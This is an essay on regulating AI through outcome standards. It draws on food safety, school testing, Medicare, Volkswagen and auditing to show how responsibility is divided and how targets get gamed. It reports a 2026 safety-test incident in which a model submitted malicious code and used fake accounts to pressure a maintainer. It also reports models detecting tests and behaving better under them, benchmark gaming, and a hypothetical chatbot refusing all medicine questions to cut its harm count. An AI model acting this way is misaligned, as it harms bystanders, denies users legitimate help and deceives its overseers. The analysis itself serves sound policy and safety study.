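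Evidence about an individual can change the odds. The case is much stronger than average if the log shows that the chatbot recommended the fatal dose, and weaker if the log is mostly recipes. The fraction can also understate the harm, because it counts only the net increase. If the chatbot prevented five overdoses and caused 15, the total would still rise from 20 to 30, but the chatbot would have caused half of the cases rather than a third.

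A regulator that limits the total number of overdoses can hold the developer responsible for the ten extra ones without deciding which users they were, which is an advantage of an outcome standard over lawsuits. But the figure of ten depends on the estimate that 20 overdoses would have happened without the chatbot. If people who ask a chatbot about medicines are more often ill or distressed than the comparison group, the true baseline might be 28 and the excess only two. Even if the baseline is exactly 20, chance makes a count of 30 consistent with a relative risk anywhere from 1.0 to 2.1, and so with an attributable fraction from 1% to 53%.

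### Contamination that arrives from a supplier

None of this settles whether the model's developer or the company that built the app should be held responsible for the extra cases. American food regulators faced the same problem with meat. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) limited how often salmonella could appear in samples of raw meat. A plant that made ground beef passed if no more than five of 53 samples contained salmonella. A plant that kept failing could lose its federal inspectors, and it couldn't legally sell meat without them. Strictly speaking, this was a test standard, because inspectors counted contaminated samples rather than sick people, but the same problem of attribution arises when regulators count illnesses.

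Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, ground beef but didn't slaughter cattle. Salmonella lives in the animals' intestines and usually gets onto the meat at slaughter. Inspectors found it in 47% of the company's samples in the first round of testing and in about 21% in the second. When the USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors during a third round, the company sued, and in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001) a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. The law allowed the department to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions, which the court took to mean conditions inside the plant. The court held the salmonella limit invalid because the tests also picked up salmonella that arrived on suppliers' beef, so a plant could pass or fail whether or not it was clean.

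The court was interpreting one statute, and Congress could have passed another that made grinders responsible for all the beef they sold. That law would have been defensible, because a grinder chooses its suppliers and can test their beef and send it back. Supreme Beef therefore had some control over the contamination, even if it didn't create it. After the ruling, the USDA kept testing but could no longer close a plant simply for failing the salmonella limit.

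In August 2024 the department proposed banning the sale of raw chicken and turkey that had at least ten salmonella bacteria per gram and contained one of the most dangerous strains. Under this ban, it would no longer have mattered where the bacteria came from. The department had earlier considered making plants test flocks on arrival, but left that out of the proposal. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025, after thousands of comments, and said it needed to consider the issues further.

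A hospital that builds a service on somebody else's model is in much the same position as the beef grinder. A laboratory can test beef when it arrives at the plant and again when it leaves, and the difference is what the plant added. Regulators could try running the same test on the supplied model and the finished service. This would work for some faults, such as the service recommending dangerous doses more often than the model does. But an AI service can also fail in ways that none of its parts do on their own.

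### What each party knows and controls

Reed and colleagues describe a chain of four parties. They separate two roles that the word "deployer" often covers: the firm that adapts a model for some purpose, and the business that then uses it. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trained the model | The model's limits and the ways it is known to fail | Training and built-in safeguards |
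| Deployer, a software firm that turns the model into a loan tool | The lending industry in general | The tool's instructions, data and connections to other systems |
| User, the bank | Its own customers and how its staff use the tool | Whether to use the tool, and what checks to add |
| Affected person, the loan applicant | The decision, and perhaps little else | Almost nothing |

No party knows everything about the system. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the bank may not know about a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when the parts work together. Suppose the developer trains its model to give complete answers, the software firm shortens long documents to save money, and the bank asks for a quick yes or no. Each choice is sensible, but the model may then invent an income figure for an applicant whose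 payslips were on the missing page. There may be no good answer to the question of which company caused the rejection.

A regulator's powers can also cover only part of the chain from developer to harm. When illegal AI-generated images spread on the social network X, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, could investigate whether X had dealt with the risk that its users would see them. But it had no power to investigate how the standalone version of the AI chatbot Grok created such images.

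### How a weak rule can make products less safe

The data protection and financial rules that demand outcomes mostly regulate only the business nearest the harm, which is easy to find and has often had a regulator for decades. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a simple economic model to show how regulating only that business could backfire.

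In their model, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and then a specialist firm, such as the maker of a medical app, makes it safer. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. Safer products earn more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and in this example the two firms split it equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.50, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

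Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38, which is less than the firms were already achieving. The developer can now stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.38 or leave the market. The developer saves all of its costs and loses only a little revenue, so its profit rises slightly to 0.19. The specialist does all the safety work and its profit drops to about 0.05, but it stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing. The final product reaches 0.38 instead of 0.50. Before the law, stopping work on safety would have been a bad plan for the developer, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

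In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the law requires a safety level of 0.49 and the firms renegotiate how they share the revenue. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the developer's share rises from half to 88% and the specialist makes no profit. The researchers prove that in this one-dimensional version, some weak rule will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue.

Requirements on both firms work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product reaches 1 and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm gains from the other's work on safety, but neither could count on that work until the law required it. A strong rule for specialists alone doesn't backfire in the same way. Any requirement above 0.50 raises safety, unless it is so expensive that the specialist gives up.

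The model rests on simplifying assumptions: that the regulator can measure safety exactly and catch every breach, that customers pay for safety they may not be able to see, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer neglects. A small medical-app company can add filters and warnings, but it usually can't retrain the model, so a developer's neglect might do more damage in practice than in the model. Nobody knows how often any of this happens, but the incentive is plausible.

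### The July 2026 test

An incident during a safety test shows that responsibility can be hard to divide even when there are few parties and good records. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

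Anthropic trained the model, and in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the institute ran a test in which the model could reach a stranger's project. The attack could not have reached the project if the institute had cut off the internet, and there would presumably have been no attack if Anthropic had trained a model that refused to deceive people. The counterfactual test therefore makes each of them responsible for the whole incident, so their shares add up to 200%.

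The institute's researchers could replay the scenario and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a prisoner's release. When they told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. This is evidence against the explanation that the model thought it was in a simulation, and so suggests that its training was responsible. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which also suggests that the developer can affect this conduct. But those models more often said that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't think they are.

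It seems fair to hold the institute responsible for exposing a stranger to the model, and Anthropic responsible for what the model was inclined to do. An outcome standard that counted only actual harm would hold neither responsible, because no harm occurred.

### Strict responsibility, shares and logs

The simplest way to deal with the difficulty of tracing a harm is to hold one party responsible for the outcome, whatever it knew. Data protection authorities already do this to organisations that use AI. An affected person then knows whom to complain to, and the business has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. The companies can settle separately who pays in the end.

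Strict responsibility works best when the responsible business has enough bargaining power to make its suppliers cooperate. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource their IT to make sure the supplier discloses important problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI companies to resist making similar promises, because the companies can't predict what an autonomous system will do. A large bank might get those promises anyway, but a restaurant or a small charity probably wouldn't.

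Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI, but would also hold developers and deployers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer, and it avoids the weakness of regulating only the last firm in the chain. But as the July test shows, no formula can determine each party's share of responsibility. Somebody has to judge who should have prevented the harm, and companies with good lawyers will dispute that judgment.

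Britain has a more limited way of regulating suppliers to financial firms. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then submit annual self-assessments, test its response to possible failures and rehearse for incidents. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. These duties are process standards, and they protect the financial system more than the individual loan applicant. Foreign governments may also object when their companies are designated.

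Better records would help under any of these arrangements. Reed and colleagues want reviewers to have access to logs, test results and system documentation while an AI system is running, and perhaps the authority to suspend it. A log can record what instructions the deployer gave, what the user asked and whether the safeguards were on. The model's explanation of its own behavior can't replace these records, because a plausible explanation may be false.

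Companies have reasons not to keep such logs. Chat records contain people's medical and financial secrets, and suppliers want to protect their own secrets. Thorough records, like a careful search for harms, also expose a firm to penalties, so a regulator would have to require the same minimum records from every firm. Even that requirement wouldn't cover models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where the developer may never see a log.

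## How targets are gamed, and what limits it

Even a regulator that can count harms and trace them to a developer should expect the developer to look for the cheapest way to lower the count. Sometimes that is to make the product safer. When it isn't, the developer may game the measure, which means improving the measured result without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. The Work Programme's contractors did this when they neglected the clients least likely to find jobs. Teachers, hospitals and carmakers have gamed their targets in other ways, and economists have worked out roughly how much is lost by using a bad measure.

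### Why people neglect what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to teach whatever was in the test.

In the economists' model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker takes attention away from the others. The right bonus for a task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure the worker's other tasks. If important tasks are impossible to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when some of the output is easy to count. An employer can also restrict what the worker does instead of rewarding results, or give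 the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The job of making an AI model safe would be hard to divide in this way, because one round of training can affect everything the model does.

A measure can also reward things that have no value. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their risk (how much luck affects them) and their distortion (how far the actions that raise them differ from the actions that do some good). Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, set out a version of Baker's model that becomes quite simple if we ignore luck.

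Suppose a developer can take several actions, in amounts a = (a₁, a₂, ...). The list f gives the real value of one unit of each action, and the list g gives how much one unit of each raises the measure. The total value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ..., and the measured result is g·a. The developer's cost is |a|²/2, half the sum of the squared amounts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the last.

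If the regulator pays b for each point on the measure, the developer earns most by choosing a = b × g. In other words, it does each action in proportion to how much the action counts. The value created, minus the developer's cost, is then b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2. This is largest when

b = (f·g) / (g·g)

and the gain is then (f·g)² / 2(g·g). A regulator that could pay for real value directly would get (f·f)/2. Dividing the first gain by the second gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g if we draw them as arrows. When the arrows point the same way, the regulator gets the whole of the possible gain. When they are at right angles, it gets nothing.

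Let the first action be making a model safer and the second be manipulating the score, which does nobody any good. Then f = (1, 0). If both actions raise the score equally, g = (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and cos²θ is one half. The best payment is also one half:

| Payment per point | Measured result | Real value | Developer's cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
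| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paying 1 for real value only | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So even the best payment loses half the possible gain. A regulator that didn't know about the manipulation would probably pay the full 1 per point. It would see the measured result double, but the cost of the manipulation would use up the entire benefit.

The loss grows as manipulation gets easier. If a unit of manipulation raises the score three times as much as a unit of real work, the best payment is only 0.1 and the regulator loses 90% of the gain. If manipulation does as much harm as real work does good, so that f = (1, −1) and g = (1, 1), then f·g is zero and the regulator should attach no money to the score, which is the same conclusion as in the case for the fixed wage but for a different reason.

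Kaarbøe and Olsen add that people can have a reason to game a measure even when nobody pays them directly for scoring well. A teacher with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores can lead to a higher salary later or a better class. AI developers similarly have a reason to chase high scores on well-known tests, whether or not a regulator looks at them, because those scores attract customers and investors.

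### Teachers with erasers

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach consequences to a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and officials could then close it and dismiss or move the staff. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up. After the test, school staff erased stray pencil marks from the answer sheets, which gave dishonest teachers a good opportunity to correct the answers too.

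Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched eight years of answer sheets for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by a fall the next year. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from half the class, or pupils who got the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. These signs rarely occur together in honest classes. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure was probably higher, because their method missed many cases. When they tested it by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, they detected the changes less than 60% of the time.

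In 2002 the school system let them choose about 120 classrooms to test again a few weeks later, with specially trained staff in charge. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe the design. These were the gains in reading since the previous spring, when the average for the whole city was 14.3 points:

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
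| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes of suspected cheats lost more than half of their gains, while those of apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the system had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

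Teachers cheated in response to fairly weak threats. The city hadn't dismissed the staff of any elementary school on probation. In a class one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on any one test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating didn't increase in classes with average or better scores, which faced little risk from either policy.

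Practical obstacles also affected how much teachers cheated. Teachers were about 50% more likely to cheat if they gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less likely if the class combined two grades that took different papers. Jacob and Levitt concluded that proper supervision could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at a fairly low cost. It would not stop other kinds of gaming, though. They cite research finding that schools fed pupils more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period.

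### Patients who do not count as readmissions

Since October 2012 Medicare has cut its payments to American hospitals whose patients come back too often within 30 days. The penalties first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. The measure is sensible because a patient who returns quickly may have gone home too early or without enough help.

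Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that readmissions for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. But a return counts as a readmission only if the hospital formally admits the patient. A patient who spends the night in a hospital bed "under observation" is an outpatient in Medicare's records. Over the same years, the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%.

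Zuckerman's team found no sign that the hospitals with the largest increases in observation also had the largest falls in readmissions, which is evidence against a deliberate switch from one to the other. Wadhera and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2019) counted every return to hospital and found that the total rose slightly between 2012 and 2015, because emergency department visits and observation stays increased by more than readmissions fell. Whatever the hospitals intended, readmissions, which Medicare penalised, fell while patients came back at least as often overall.

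A change in billing also explains part of the improvement. Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how ill its patients are, based on the diagnoses on their bills. Shortly before the penalties began, new billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, which made patients look sicker on paper and lowered the adjusted rate. Ody and colleagues calculated in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that allowing for this change removes 48% of the apparent decline. The extra diagnoses were presumably real, so the adjusted rate could fall without any hospital lying.

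The 30-day limit also rewards delay, because a patient who returns on day 31 adds nothing to the hospital's penalty. Delay is more worrying than the paperwork, since a patient who needs a bed might die waiting for one. Gupta and colleagues found in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2018 that 30-day readmissions for heart failure fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. In *JAMA* the same year, Wadhera and colleagues examined about eight million hospital stays and found that deaths after discharge rose faster than before among patients with heart failure or pneumonia, mostly among those who had not been readmitted.

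Other evidence casts doubt on the claim that the penalties killed people, which remains unproven. Deaths from heart failure were already rising before the programme. When Wadhera's team counted deaths from the day of admission instead of the day of discharge, they found no significant increase, so some patients who would have died in hospital may have died at home instead. Dharmarajan and colleagues had reported in 2017 that the hospitals with the largest falls in readmissions did not have rising death rates. Medicare could not have settled the question with its readmission measure, because a patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission.

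### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators used to test new diesel cars mainly in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, points out that the company evaded the limit for seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back.

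Coglianese concludes that the flexibility of a performance standard also lets firms find ways round it. Even a firm that meets a standard honestly can defeat its purpose. When American regulators required medicine bottles that children couldn't open, manufacturers made bottles that many adults couldn't open either. Some of those adults left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Similarly, regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed were dangerous to children and small adults.

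Coglianese (2017) concludes in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based rules can fail when a regulator can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. In Volkswagen's case, the weakness was monitoring. Regulators knew which gas they were worried about and could measure it well, but they measured it in the laboratory rather than on the road. A rule requiring particular equipment would not have helped much, because the cars already had pollution controls and the software turned them down. An outcome standard based on road measurements would have been far harder to cheat than the laboratory limit, which was a test standard.

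### What AI developers could do

A developer that runs its own safety tests and reports the scores has the same opportunity to cheat as the Chicago teachers. There is no sign that the leading developers forge results, and they have little need to, because many legitimate choices affect a score, such as how many attempts the model gets, how the instructions are worded and which version of the model is entered.

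These choices matter a lot on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used by developers to compare models. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had labelled this version experimental and tuned it for conversation, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release. Choosing the version with the highest score inflates the result through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

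Developers can also train a model on the test, either deliberately or by accident when questions on the web get into the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. If a law required a model to refuse 99% of a published list of dangerous requests, a developer could train it on the list until it passed, but the model might still answer the same requests when they were worded differently.

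Outcome standards are harder to prepare for, but a company can still game them by changing who is counted. A chatbot company that faced a limit on poisonings could refuse all questions about medicines. Its count would fall, but some of the people it turned away would get worse advice elsewhere. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites research which found that public report cards similarly encouraged American hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A company can also lower its rate of harm by adding safe cases. A robotaxi company with a limit on injuries per million miles could send empty cars round quiet streets at night until it had enough safe miles.

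The AI equivalent of an observation stay is a harm that falls just outside the definition. Suppose a limit covers advice from a company's chatbot but not from other firms' apps that use the same model. The company could close its own medical service and sell the model to an app maker, and the same bad advice would no longer count. Similarly, a limit on deaths would not count people who survive with liver damage. As with the medicine bottles, even a developer acting in good faith can easily make another harm worse without noticing while it works hard to reduce the one the rule covers.

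### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone programming it to. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks were more common in newer Claude models than in older ones when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July 2026 incident. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, also recorded more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

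It does no harm for a model to recognise a test if it would have behaved the same way anyway. To check this, researchers can look for the activity inside the model associated with the idea of being tested, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Such experiments are useful but rather crude, because suppressing one idea may disturb others. Reading the model's reasoning isn't a complete check either, since a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

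Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, a developer may game a test without knowing it. Training rewards a model for behaving well in exercises, many of them artificial, and the model may learn to behave well in situations that look like exercises. A developer can accidentally strengthen this tendency by training several versions and releasing the one with the best safety score, which will sometimes be the one that is best at spotting tests.

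A regulator that had to prove intent would therefore struggle. American emissions law avoids this difficulty by defining a "defeat device" mostly by its effect. With some exceptions, the term covers any part of a vehicle's design that makes its pollution controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. A similar rule for AI could hold a developer responsible for any difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, however it arose. Intent would still matter for how harshly to treat the developer, because a company that discovers such a difference and keeps advertising the test score is no longer innocent.

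### Using several measures

If one measure rewards manipulation, adding a second can sometimes cancel the reward. In the worked example above, suppose the regulator can also measure manipulation, with a second measure of (0, 1). The regulator adds 1 to the developer's reward for each point on the original score and deducts 1 for each unit of manipulation. The developer's best response is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is all real work, and the regulator gets the full gain. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) shows that a well-designed set of measures can perfectly align the interests of owners and employees if all the measures are verifiable.

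The additional measure has to respond differently to manipulation, because a second score that the same trick raises just as much is useless. For example, the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools combines several indicators, and schools have gamed them one at a time. Ederer and colleagues describe schools that admitted fewer full-time students to raise their average test score, and schools that created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

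Regulators have had more success when they added a measure of whatever the original standard had damaged. They eventually required medicine bottles that are hard for children to open but manageable for adults, and they introduced a more sophisticated test for air bags. Medicare could count emergency visits, observation stays and deaths alongside readmissions. For a medical chatbot, a regulator could count both harmful answers and refusals of reasonable questions, so that the company would gain nothing by having it refuse everything. This remedy applies fairly well to AI, but only for side effects that somebody has already thought of.

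### Keeping the test secret

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates who don't know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues examine when this argument holds. In their model, an agent has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the agent concentrates too much on the easy one. If the employer instead chooses between two sets of weights at random, and the agent doesn't know which will apply while working, a cautious agent will put effort into both tasks.

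Secrecy makes the agent bear more risk, so the agent will want more pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the agent has no private knowledge, if the agent isn't cautious enough, or if the employer doesn't much need a balance between the tasks. AI developers certainly know more than regulators about which harms are cheap to fix, and the public needs protection from all the serious ones. It is less clear whether a very rich company is cautious enough to worry about an unpredictable fine.

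Punishing a company for breaking a rule it could not have known would be unfair, so a regulator can publish the list of harms and keep only the questions secret. Learner drivers similarly know what the examiner will assess but not which route they will take. However, most leading models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can record the questions as the tester sends them. Unless the tester can run the model elsewhere or the developer agrees not to look at the questions, each one may be usable only once.

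Secret questions are a good defence against training on the test, but not against other kinds of gaming. They wouldn't have stopped the Chicago teachers from changing answers afterwards. Jacob and Levitt found that the cheating they detected was no more common when the schools reused an old test. Secret questions also don't help when a model recognises the style of a test it has never seen.

### Measuring ordinary use

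The European Union responded to the diesel scandal by requiring emissions tests on ordinary roads. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass these tests, which use portable equipment, although the EU at first allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

For chatbots, an auditor could take a random sample of real conversations, remove the names and check the answers. This deals with test recognition better than any other remedy, because the auditor picks the conversations after they have finished, so the model has no test to recognise. Before a release, a developer can also feed old conversations to the new model and compare its answers. That works less well for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on other computer systems. Letting an untested agent send real emails is risky, and an agent given a simulated inbox may recognise that it is being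 tested.

Sampling can measure a common fault such as wrong doses, but finding a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations would take an enormous sample. Sampling also can't show in time whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because the regulator needs to know that before anyone asks. Regulators have no real alternative to testing for such dangers before release, and they will have to treat a good result with some suspicion.

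### Auditors who do not depend on the firm

All of these remedies require honest measurement. The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a reform to this system, covering 473 factories.

Under the normal system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same chimneys, 59% were over the limit. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit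 for 73% of factories, which made them appear to comply without the readings being suspiciously low.

For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more. False reports that a factory was within a limit fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began.

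Much of this could work for AI. A regulator could charge developers a fee, assign the auditors itself and have a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute repeat some of the tests. New York's law on hiring software leaves the employer to find and pay the independent auditor, who therefore still has a reason to please the employer, as auditors in Gujarat had to please their customers. But AI has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had engineers, and random assignment won't achieve much if there are only three firms to choose from. The developer would also have to keep the audited version available so that a second auditor could test the same model. Even an honest auditor will report a good result if the model detects the audit and behaves better during it.

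Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator treated violations. It issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor was honest.

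## Payments, fines and liability when a target is missed

The Gujarat factories showed that missing a target has to cost a company money. Economists say the penalty a company expects should equal the harm it causes.

If the regulator catches every breach, the fine can equal the harm, H. If it catches only a share p of breaches, the company expects to pay p times the fine, so the rule becomes

fine = H / p

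Suppose a fault in a chatbot does €10 million of harm, and the regulator discovers one such fault in four. The fine should be €40 million. If it were only €10 million, the company would expect to pay €2.5 million and would save money by not making a €5 million repair. If the fine were far above €40 million, the company may withdraw a product that helps many more people than it hurts.

The same arithmetic supports lower fines for companies that report themselves, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that confesses is certain to pay, so its fine can be just under €10 million, while a company that hides the fault risks €40 million. Confessing then costs slightly less on average, and a developer that searches its logs carefully no longer pays more than one that doesn't look.

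Withholding payment is a much weaker threat. Medicare can withhold at most half of an organisation's ACCESS fee, or $210 a year for a patient on the best-paid track. That may be enough to make an app maker care about patients' blood pressure, but a stroke costs far more than $210, so governments need fines or lawsuits for serious harm.

### When the company cannot pay, or nobody sues

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). One advantage of lawsuits is that a company usually knows more about its own risks than an official does. Another is that nobody has to pay for a court case unless someone gets hurt. But the threat of a lawsuit fails if the company is likely to escape being sued, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, because a company can't lose more than it has.

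A company can escape paying for harm even when the cause can be proved. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people €20 each, the total is €20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover €20. Harm can also appear late. An AI coding tool might leave a security flaw in a hospital's software that nobody exploits for 15 years, by which time the company may have closed and its managers retired. Even a company that expects to survive will discount future payments. At 8% a year, €100 million due in 20 years counts for only about €21 million today.

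Shavell concluded that governments should often use safety rules and liability together. Advanced AI is a good example because developers know the most about their models but could cause more harm than they could pay for.

The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An imaginary developer with a turnover of €40 billion and assets of €60 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that its model will enable a cyberattack that does €100 billion of damage, and that the Commission could prove a breach of the rules in half of such cases. If the fine is set at the damage divided by the chance of proving a breach, it should be €200 billion, or five years' turnover.

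The developer could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs €50 million a year. This would spare the public an expected €500 million a year, but what the developer saves depends on what it would have to pay:

| What the developer faces after the attack | Expected cost per year | Saved by halving the risk | Worth €50 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum EU fine, half the time | €6 million | €3 million | No |
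| Certain liability, up to its assets | €600 million | €300 million | Yes |
| The whole loss | €1 billion | €500 million | Yes |

Liability works much better than the fine here, but it still wouldn't give the developer a financial reason to adopt a safeguard that cost €400 million. If the attack did €1 trillion of damage, halving the risk would be worth €5 billion a year to the public, but the developer would still save only €300 million.

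The table leaves out the customers and investors a developer would probably lose after such an attack. It also leaves out the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale, which could cost a large developer far more than 3% of turnover. The fine is already severe for small companies. The €15 million minimum applies when turnover is below €500 million, and a start-up with turnover of €20 million might not survive it.

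American fines are even smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, one thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law uses to define a catastrophic risk.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reforms show what can happen when a rule about results is combined with late damage and insolvent companies. In the 1980s, builders had to follow detailed rules that 19 government departments administered under more than 30 Acts. The Building Act 1991 replaced these with a performance-based code. The code set out what a building had to achieve, such as keeping out moisture that could make people ill, and let builders choose the materials and methods.

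A builder could follow a published "acceptable solution", which the authorities had to accept, or propose an alternative. To approve an alternative, the local council or a private certifier only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would perform. Councils and certifiers competed for this work. May adds that the Act did not require inspections during construction, and that developers could choose both where to build and who would approve the building. He describes the result as a race to the bottom.

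The leaks came from a fashion for Mediterranean-style homes with flat plaster walls, balconies and no eaves. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), an inquiry for the national building regulator, found that builders often left out or misused flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints. The walls relied on a sealed outer skin, and many had no cavity to let trapped water drain or dry. From 1995 a revised standard also allowed untreated pine frames, which rot when they get wet. Mosley (2025) notes in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* that builders agreed doing the job properly would have added little to the price.

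Large sites could have more than 50 subcontractors, many of whom the main contractor barely knew. "No-one takes overall responsibility for the project anymore," people told the inquiry. Companies that built standard houses to tried and tested designs worked under the same code and mostly avoided the leaks, so the code alone did not cause them.

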